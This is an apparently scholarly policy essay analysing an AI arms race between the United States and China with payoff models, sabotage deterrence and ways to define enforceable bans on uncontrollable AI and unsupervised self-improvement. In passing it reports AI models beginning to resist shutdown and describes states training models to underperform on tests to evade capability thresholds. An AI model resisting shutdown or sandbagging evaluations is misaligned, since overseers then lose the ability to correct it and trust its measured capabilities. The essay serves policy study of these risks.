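When its rival holds back, a state should hold back too if its expected payoff from racing alone is negative. This happens when p, the probability of losing control, is greater than W/(W + L), where W is the value of winning and L is the size of the loss from losing control. If winning is worth 10 points, losing to the rival is worth −10 and losing control is worth −90, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.10. The table gives the payoffs for values of p above and below this threshold.

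| What the states do | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one races | 5 for the racer, −14 for the other | −10 for the racer, −26 for the other |
| Both race | −4.5 each | −18 each |

With a 5% risk, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does: it gets 5 points instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if the other races. So both race, and each loses 4.5 points. Promises do not help, because each state gains by breaking its own. An enforceable ban would leave each state 4.5 points better off.

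With a 20% risk, the rivals are in an assurance game, in which each holds back if it trusts the other to hold back. Racing alone now loses 10 points, so neither state gains by cheating on a rival that complies. But a state that expects its rival to race should race as well, because it would then score −18 rather than −26. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to hold back. That minimum would be about 90% if the risk were 11%, just above the threshold, and only 11% if the risk were 50%.

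L is 90 here because the example assumes a disaster far worse than defeat. A planner who expected a loss of control that people could contain might set L at 20, and racing alone would then be worthwhile unless the risk exceeded 33%.

Rivals are seldom evenly matched, and the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to lead. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win later. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires, the model's formulas imply that mutual restraint becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about nine times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races, because the state that pauses might still win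 and would then do so safely.

States can also change their decisions over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rivals who can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes more likely the further the leading AI system gets ahead of safety research. When danger is low, both rivals race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and when it is high, racing cannot last. The model describes firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to maintain if rivals can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before the other responds.

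### When the prize grows with the danger

Greater danger from AI may not make states more willing to accept a ban if the military value of AI rises with the risk. A state expects to gain from racing alone as long as the odds of losing control, p/(1 − p), are lower than W/L, where W is the value of winning the race and L is the loss if control is lost. If the odds and W both double while L stays the same, the state has the same reason to race as before.

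The value of winning can also grow faster than the risk. Suppose AI improves so much that the risk rises from 12% to 20%, while the value of winning rises from 10 points to 30. A lone racer would have lost 2 points before the change but would gain 6 after it, so a state that would have kept a ban now has a reason to break it, even though the danger is greater. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes AI models as tools of national strategic consequence and thinks serious risks from their autonomy may soon follow, so the value of winning and the risk may both be rising already.

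Nobody knows p, and two governments may hold different beliefs about it. If one believes the risk is 5% and the other 20%, the first will race regardless. The second would have held back, but it races too because it can see that its rival will. Both will also race if each believes the risk is 20% but wrongly thinks the other believes it is 5%. Experts often disagree this much. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this magnitude.

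Outsiders can't easily tell which game the United States and China are playing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged both countries to pace AI development, but Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, described Trump and Xi as seemingly uninterested. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also judged that the two countries were not ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss.

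A government would behave this way if it put the risk at 5%, or if it put the risk at 20% and expected its rival to race. The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* blame distrust, and if they are right, inspections and patient diplomacy might be enough. If the leaders think the risk is low, an agreement would also need penalties severe enough to outweigh the gains from cheating, or evidence that changed the leaders' minds.

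### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build such AI would defeat its own purpose. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race and work out what else follows, without trying to show that superintelligence is possible or hard to control.

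The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from this:

- *War.* A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The leader could avoid this if its rival were unaware of the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, though huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it hoped to win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety.
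- *Loss of control.* A system that could defeat every army would be the worst possible one to lose control of. It would also have to improve very fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and fast improvement leaves the least time to develop methods of control.
- *Concentrated power.* The few people in charge of the system would be as dominant at home as their country was abroad. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect.

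In the model, the assumption that makes W large also makes p and L large. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state with these payoffs should cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

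Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, so the United States would have to be more than 90% confident that China would not build it. Whether weak verification is enough depends on which example is closer to reality.

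The argument also depends on states caring about little besides survival. If winning had no value beyond safety, W would be close to zero and even a small risk would justify restraint. But in a June 2026 memorandum, the US government set the goal of a "decisive and enduring" advantage, and a government that wants dominance for its own sake may accept more risk to get it.

Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This was easier to believe in 2024 than in late 2026, when companies were automating AI research with models much like the ones they sold. Katzke and Futerman also warn that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing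 power.

Their argument is therefore strongest for unsupervised self-improvement, the most likely route to a sudden decisive lead. It gives a state little reason to give up its cyber agents or long-range drones, which are useful but unlikely to bring victory over everyone.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a voluntary halt implausible because armed forces want precisely the hazardous capabilities it would cover. They rely instead on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking its data centres.

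A believable threat of sabotage could deter rivals from racing even if they don't trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone racer gained 5 points. If the racer would instead lose 10 points when sabotage stopped its project in time, racing alone would no longer bring an expected gain once the chance of such sabotage exceeded one in three.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four and that the other three are uncertain. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. Rivals may also be unable to see how far a project has got. The threat of sabotage might also not be credible, because carrying it out would risk a war. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently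 damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than sabotage an American project.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, so a state does not need to be able to retaliate after an attack, or even know who the attacker was. The paper also proposes drawing the line at a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation with no people involved. It says that most projections give such a fleet months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. Until states agree on details, ambiguity can also deter them. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattacks on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

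They are right about retaliation, but other states would find it hard to tell when their line had been crossed. Outsiders disputed METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration even though METR's assessors had seen internal data. A foreign spy agency would have to establish that people had stopped directing the research, probably with much less access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying requirement that there be some level of progress rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late.

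Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely the whole sequence is. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

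Threats of sabotage do not remove the need for an agreement either. Delaney thinks a stalemate would last only if each side could verify that the other was complying, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a path towards agreements that states can verify and enforce. Sabotage is more convincing as a penalty for breaking a ban than as a replacement for one. Even with that penalty, both states still give up the system they wanted, and they also risk an attack made by mistake.

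A state can also reduce what it would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. If this cut D from 10 points to 2, a state that put the risk at 20% would need 32% confidence in its rival, instead of 44%, before it would hold back. Such preparation could therefore make a ban easier to accept, although that is not its purpose.

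### The case against any agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects all such agreements. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the middle section on the state of AI. That section's factual claims therefore need support from other sources, but the paper's argument still deserves an answer.

Dodge and Hochberg think AI is a general industrial capability, built from chips, factories, energy and talent, and not a weapon that treaties can count and cap. This is a good objection to limiting AI as a whole, but a weaker one to prohibiting a single activity. Chemistry is also a general industrial capability, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a few of its products and provides for inspections of civilian plants. However, a chemist can identify nerve gas in a laboratory, and nobody has an equally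 good test for AI research that runs without people.

They also consider verification impossible, because inspectors cannot see what a model is used for. They are probably right about most uses of AI, but large collections of chips are easier to track, and their own proposal depends on tracking them. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to chips, and to control even the chips already in circulation. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. A government that could enforce such controls would know much about where the chips were, though not what they were computing.

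Verification would therefore be partial, and whether that is enough depends on p. A state that puts the risk at 20% can accept considerable doubt about whether its rival is complying. A state that puts it at 5% would gain by cheating whenever it could escape detection. If both states are in that position, Dodge and Hochberg are right that a ban without reliable verification would fail.

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat while the rule of law makes the United States comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. The Soviet precedent is strong, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the Global Call's models, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Versailles is a weaker precedent, because the other powers knew about the violations and chose not to act, and because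 the treaty disarmed only the defeated side.

A state that secretly makes biological weapons can reasonably expect to keep them under control, which is not true of uncontrollable AI. A government that believed AI carried a 20% risk would lose 10 points by racing alone, even if nobody found out. Anyone who predicts that China will cheat is therefore partly predicting that its leaders think the risk is low or expect the United States to cheat first.

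Their hardest objection to answer is that limits favour whoever is behind. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Suppose this lead gives the United States an 80% chance of winning a race with China, with the other figures unchanged.

| Risk of losing control | US payoff if both race | Chinese payoff if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | −10.2 |
| 20% | −13.2 | −22.8 |

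At a 5% risk, the United States should refuse the ban, because it does better in the race than the 0 it would get under a ban. At 20%, both countries should want the ban, though China still gains more from it. The American answer changes at a risk of about 6%. Below that, Dodge and Hochberg's point is decisive. Above it, if the United States refused because China would gain more, it would be giving up a gain of its own.

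The leading state also has to worry about pausing alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leading state with an 88% chance of winning may find it sensible to pause while its rival finds it sensible to race. If the winner takes everything, this happens when losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If losing control is worse than that, both states pause.

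The wording of the ban can reduce the imbalance. A cap on capability lets the state behind catch up until it reaches the cap, whereas a ban on unsupervised self-improvement lets the leader keep using its larger supply of chips for human-directed research.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China the technology and develop its own as quickly as possible. That might raise the American chance of winning, but it would not stop the winner from losing control. On the model's figures, even a country certain to win should not race if the risk of losing control is above 10%. They acknowledge that AI models have begun to resist shutdown, and they want to limit who obtains such models, but they propose nothing to keep an American system under American control. A longer lead could help if the United States used the extra time for safety work, but then it would not be developing the technology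 as quickly as possible.

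## Whether the line still binds once it is written as a rule

A red line binds if it stops at least one party from doing something it would otherwise have done. Inspectors also need an operational definition, which specifies what to measure and which result counts as a violation. The phrase "no uncontrollable AI" specifies neither. Two inspectors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its owner had broken the rule.

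Drafters can make the phrase more exact in four main ways. They can describe the forbidden system by its properties, require a person to authorise certain steps, limit what a system can do, or limit the chips and research that go into making it. These rules differ in which systems they would stop, what inspectors would measure, and how a state could obey the wording while carrying on as before.

Drafters can weaken any ban until states give up nothing by signing it. Every navy could sign a ban on glass battleships, for example, because no navy would build one. The claim that states would lose nothing by banning uncontrollable AI therefore matters only if the ban would still remove some of the danger.

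### Rules on properties: China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked, the delegation confirmed that it did not support banning their development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). On the day of the announcement the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out.

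China listed five characteristics of such weapons in a 2018 paper, which Lawfare quotes. It repeated them with small changes in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), this time as the marks of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- *Lethality*: the weapon has a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- *Autonomy*: there is an "absence of human intervention and control" from the start of the task to its end.
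- *Impossibility of termination*: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- *Indiscriminate killing*: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- *Evolution*: it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The 2022 paper suggests a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon that lacks even one of them escapes the ban, as a few invented examples show:

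| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Nobody can stop it | Kills anyone | Learns beyond expectations | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine with no self-destruct device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that hunts tanks alone but obeys a recall signal | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The same drone after the enemy jams its link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-learning swarm that attacks anyone for two days, unless recalled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
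| Self-learning swarm that attacks anyone and that nobody can recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No general would want the last weapon, because it might kill the army that launched it. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so using it would be illegal even without the rule. A state that wanted a similar weapon could comply with the rule by adding a recall signal. *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the definition "somewhat narrow", which understates how narrow it is.

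Inspectors would also struggle to apply the definition. To establish that a weapon had learned more than people expected, they would need to know what its designers expected, and often they could tell only after the weapon had surprised everyone. China evidently sees the difficulty, since it encourages states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

China defines the class so tightly because, the paper argues, a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. The paper calls for states to regulate the remaining "acceptable" weapons, which must always stay under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. But each country would choose its own measures, and some weapons fit neither class. A jammed drone, for example, is not acceptable because officers cannot suspend it, but it also does not meet the conditions for being unacceptable.

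China's proposal would ban a weapon that closely resembles uncontrollable AI, since nobody can stop it and it learns in ways nobody foresaw. The proposal is a good example of a ban that states could accept without giving anything up, because it would cancel no programme. A weapon that lacks some of the banned characteristics might acquire them by accident, but the ban would then apply only after its owner had lost control of it.

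With a small change in wording, the ban would require states to give up something they value. If it covered any lethal weapon that nobody could stop and that learned beyond its designers' expectations, whether or not it attacked indiscriminately, it might prohibit an undersea drone that revises its own plans while out of contact for months. Some navies may well want such a drone.

In early September 2026 the expert group at the UN talks agreed by consensus on a far broader description. Its text defines a lethal autonomous weapon by the ability to identify, select and engage a target and cause death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The weapon need not be indiscriminate, impossible to stop or able to learn. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the definition may reach ordinary sensors, because it covers parts "operating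 together", whereas earlier drafts covered only parts functionally integrated with a weapon. In a network where any of several sensors can find a target and any of several launchers can fire, the parts that count as the "weapon" could change from one attack to the next.

China did not block this text, though it could have. A broad definition is easy to accept when it carries no obligation, and the draft's prohibitions were in other paragraphs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states in August not to narrow the definition because everything else in the draft depended on it. But Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiating a treaty.

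The opponents largely got their way. A week of talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any one of the 128 countries in the convention can block a decision. China (2025) considers the convention the most appropriate forum.

China offered a full ban on a weapon nobody wants, and the expert group agreed on a broad definition with no ban. Neither requires a state to give up anything it wants. To make the line binding, drafters have to combine a definition that covers real weapons with an obligation to give them up.

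### Rules on authorisation: what one signature can cover

The Global Call's sample line on self-improvement would forbid AI systems from improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". Inspectors could check this quickly by asking to see the authorisation.

Suppose the director of a state laboratory signs an order on 1 January that lets the laboratory's research system design, train and deploy improved versions of itself until 31 December, using up to 100,000 chips. The system replaces itself in March, and its successors do the same in June and September. By December nobody in the laboratory understands how the current version works. This doesn't break the rule, because a human explicitly authorised the replacements in January.

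Real laboratories have not gone that far, but the clause would permit what they do now. OpenAI first gave other models a significant role in supervising training when it trained GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company chose to train the model this way, so it could easily have provided a signature.

The clause would stop only a system that improved itself without anyone's permission. No government is planning one, so the value a state forgoes (F) is about zero. The clause would still help a little, because a laboratory would have to keep records and could not disclaim responsibility for an agent that started its own training run. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 asked that self-improvement require human help as well as approval. A laboratory could meet this stricter requirement with trivial help unless the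 rule defined how much was enough.

A version that binds would need at least four additions:

- *A narrow scope.* One signature covers one training run of a stated size and purpose, and it lapses after a month.
- *A signatory who can refuse.* The person has enough time and information to judge the proposal, and gains nothing by approving it.
- *An independent assessment.* The person does not rely only on a summary written by the AI system that wants permission.
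- *Matching records.* Inspectors can compare the approvals with what the chips were doing, and so find runs that nobody approved.

The amount of review work depends mostly on which steps need a person's approval. Suppose a research system proposes 2,000 experiments a week, 20 of which are large training runs, and a careful review takes two hours. Reviewing only the large runs takes 40 hours a week, or one full-time reviewer. Reviewing everything takes 4,000 hours, or a hundred reviewers. A government could easily staff a review of the large runs. But the system might discover a much better training method through the 1,980 small experiments, and the person reviewing the large runs would see only the result.

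Inspectors would also have to establish whether the reviewers were actually examining the proposals. They could slip in decoy proposals, each with a serious flaw, and count how many the reviewers reject. If a reviewer had to reject at least 12 of 20 decoys to pass, one who catches 80% of flaws would pass about 99 times out of 100, while one who catches only 30% would pass about once in 200.

This test would turn "meaningful human control" into a number, which few proposals do. But the decoys would have to look like the laboratory's research, so the inspectors would need to know that research well. Exposure (E), the harm from what foreign inspectors learn, would then be considerable. The laboratory might also assign its best reviewers to the approvals that inspectors were likely to test.

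### Capability thresholds in company policies

Drafters could instead forbid AI that is able to do some specified thing. The leading companies already have thresholds of this kind for automated AI research, so their policies are the nearest thing to a trial of such a rule:

- *OpenAI* makes self-improvement one of three dangerous capabilities that it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as "High" if it helps each researcher about as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It counts as "Critical" if it can do AI research better than the best people, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for months.
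- *Google DeepMind* had two levels in its 2025 framework. AI reaches one when it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when it could do all the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost.
- *Anthropic* sets its threshold at twice the fastest earlier rate of progress.

All three companies try to measure how much AI speeds up research, which requires a baseline and a good deal of judgement. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. With a range this wide, whether a company has broken a limit can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under a treaty limit of 2 times, Anthropic would probably have been allowed to continue if inspectors had to prove a violation, but would have had to stop if it had to prove that it was below the limit.

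Anthropic has kept developing models even though its July models had, in METR's view, plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. It did hold back some AI-research skills in Claude Fable 5.2.

The clearest case of a model crossing a top threshold involves hacking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out two ways a model could reach the Critical level for cyber capability under its framework. The model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It first concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and later that Astra had reached that level.

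OpenAI then released the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists precautions including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and more monitoring. Axios reported that selected organisations got access first, that paying customers would follow within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest hacking abilities.

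*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped design the first responsible scaling policies with METR, describes the original idea as a conditional rule that treats training a model with a certain capability as unsafe unless certain protections are in place. A company that crosses the threshold can therefore continue once it has taken precautions, whereas a red line would require it to stop. If a treaty copied a company's threshold without adding a requirement to stop, a state could keep its cyber agents as long as it kept them well secured.

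If crossing the line did mean stopping, the rule would clearly bind, and F would be very large. OpenAI's cyber threshold would forbid both GPT-6 Astra, an existing product that defenders use, and any military model at least as good at hacking.

Companies have also rewritten their thresholds. Anthropic issued its first policy in September 2023 and put four versions into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the last of which revised its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. The baseline for AI research has changed too. Under the October 2024 policy, AI progress counted as dramatically accelerated if one year brought as much progress as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The newer threshold replaces the average with the fastest sustained rate. If progress had averaged 10 points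 a year and reached 14 in its fastest period, the threshold would have risen from 20 points to 28. The two versions measure progress differently, so the size of the real change is hard to estimate, but a fast period is a more demanding baseline than an average.

There may be good reasons for such revisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A treaty would be harder to rewrite because each state would need its rival's consent. It would therefore be more likely to bind, but a badly chosen threshold would also be harder to correct.

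A state that wanted to evade a capability threshold could show inspectors a model weaker than its best, train a model to do badly on the tests, or split its research among several laboratories so that none appeared to be moving fast. To prevent this, inspectors would need access to the best internal models and the tools that bring out their full abilities. An intelligence agency would be very reluctant to let a rival's inspectors learn exactly which networks its model could break into.

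### Limits on chips and research

Inspectors can count chips without knowing what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty on this basis. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the amount of computing used to train any new model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

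| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

The coalition would also track newly made chips, find existing ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the number of operations that requires approval and about two years to reach the number that is forbidden. A state could cheat with a small hidden cluster but would gain very little at first.

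The line would bind immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Leading laboratories would have to cancel their next models, including ones their operators could control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets, possibly for decades. They accept this because they think racing towards superintelligence is much worse.

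The Institute's draft would let people keep using existing models, including any that could already break into networks. They would therefore give up less under the ban, but some of the danger would remain.

A fixed limit also weakens with time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing would not pause AI even if it were below what developers commonly use, because better algorithms and training data would continue to improve the models. A short formula gives the delay before a developer working within the limit can match an existing model:

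t = log(M/L) / log(g)

- t is the delay in years.
- M is the computing used to train the existing model.
- L is the limit.
- g is the factor by which better methods reduce the computing needed each year.

The table uses three invented values of g.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Delay for a model at 4 times the limit | Delay for a model at 1,000 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5.3 years | 26 years |
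| 3 times | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 7 months | 3 years |

If methods improve threefold each year, a developer could legally match DeepSeek-R1 in just over a year. The coalition could lower the limit to keep pace, but after about four years it would have fallen a hundredfold, to the level where monitoring now begins. Inspectors would then have to police much smaller clusters, many of which belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

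Slowing the improvement in methods has a much larger effect than a modest change in the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some machine-learning research and any research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors cannot count ideas, so the coalition would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods. A state could break this part of the agreement with only a few good researchers who can keep quiet and enough chips for small experiments.

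Progress since the draft appeared has made this harder. Existing models now do much of the work of AI research, and the draft leaves those models in use. A state could use thousands of copies to look for better training methods without starting a forbidden training run. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do, so E would rise sharply. Inspectors would also struggle to tell training from ordinary use, since a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training time producing output, just as it does for customers. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

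The line binds only while states remain in the agreement. Finke looked at eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They dealt mainly with how an individual state could leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what conditions must be met before development can safely continue. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

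Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one. A right to leave makes signing less risky, because a government that has misjudged the danger can change its mind. But it also means the agreement can delay a determined state by at most four months, which is less than the seven-month lead Finke estimates the United States has over China. If the limit lasted for a fixed period, members could also collect chips and plan training runs while it was in force, then start all the runs on the day it expired.

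### What a ban on superintelligence would cover

Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence rather than AI in general. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

The American government has since made the word "superintelligence" much less useful to drafters. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026) adopted "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general. A treaty that banned superintelligence in this sense would ban all AI, including spam filters. If the treaty used the older sense instead, each government could claim that it had agreed to something else. It is unclear whether American law yet has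 a separate term for AI that far exceeds people, so negotiators cannot rely on borrowing one.

Drafters would need to write their own definition, and the usual one is hard to apply. If superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at all cognitive tasks, a state could comply by leaving its system bad at one of them. China's five conditions have the same weakness, but this definition has thousands of conditions. Drafters could instead choose 100 tasks and forbid any system that beat the best human experts at 95 of them, but a laboratory could then build one that beat them at 94. The other six tasks would make little difference to an army if the system was superhuman at strategy, hacking and AI research.

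Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem by regulating the computing that might produce superintelligence. Governments would not have to agree on what intelligence is, but the rule would forbid many systems that nobody would describe as superintelligent.

### Whether a line can bind cheaply

The table compares the rules by what they would cost a state and how well they would work. The ratings are rough judgements.

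| Rule | Cost to a state | Ease of checking | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties: China's five conditions | Almost nothing | Low, because nobody can measure unexpected learning | Very high: add a recall signal |
| Authorisation: any signature | Almost nothing | High | Very high: sign once for the whole year |
| Authorisation: an independent review of each large training run | Small now, larger as AI speeds up | Moderate, with inspectors in the laboratory | Moderate: make progress through small experiments |
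| Capability: stop once AI crosses a threshold | Large | Low near the threshold | Fairly high: hide the best model |
| Inputs: limits on chips and research | Very large | High for chips, low for research | Low at first, higher as methods improve |

The rules that impose almost no burden prevent very little, but the burden does not rise exactly in line with the protection. Reviewing each large training run looks like the best trade-off, since it would slow a laboratory only slightly in 2026 and would make it harder for AI to build its successor unnoticed. It would not prevent everything supporters of a ban fear, and the weaknesses in the last column are serious.

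Lamberth and Scharre suggest that weapons are easier to ban before armed forces rely on them. Signing early is therefore another way to reduce what a state loses under a ban, because it avoids having to undo that reliance. Suppose a state expects automated research without people to be worth nothing this year, 10 points next year, 40 the year after, and nothing beyond that. If it signs a ban now, it gives up 50 points. If it signs in two years, it gives up only the last 40, but by then it may have dismissed its human researchers and reorganised its laboratories. Reversing those changes might take another 20 points, bringing the total loss to 60.

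On these figures, a government gives up 60 points if it waits to sign and 50 if it signs early. Signing early therefore avoids only a small part of the loss, and a government that foresees the rest will weigh it before signing. An early ban is much easier mainly when governments are unsure what the capability will be worth, or when no ministry, company or military command yet has a programme to defend.

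Once written, the line must still hold when the capability arrives. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when its models were well short of the thresholds, and released its first Critical model with extra safeguards less than three years later. A company can make that decision alone, so the case is only weak evidence about treaties. The weapons talks are a closer comparison. States began them early, but ABC News quotes Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying they were in their 14th year. Activists say that armed forces have already used drones that choose and strike targets on their own.

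The early period is over for autonomous hacking and AI-assisted research, because states and companies already depend on both. It may not be over for AI that builds its successors without human direction. In June 2026, Anthropic's staff were still choosing the problems and judging the results. A rule requiring them to keep doing so would not have cancelled any existing programme, but it would have denied the company a speed-up it already expected.
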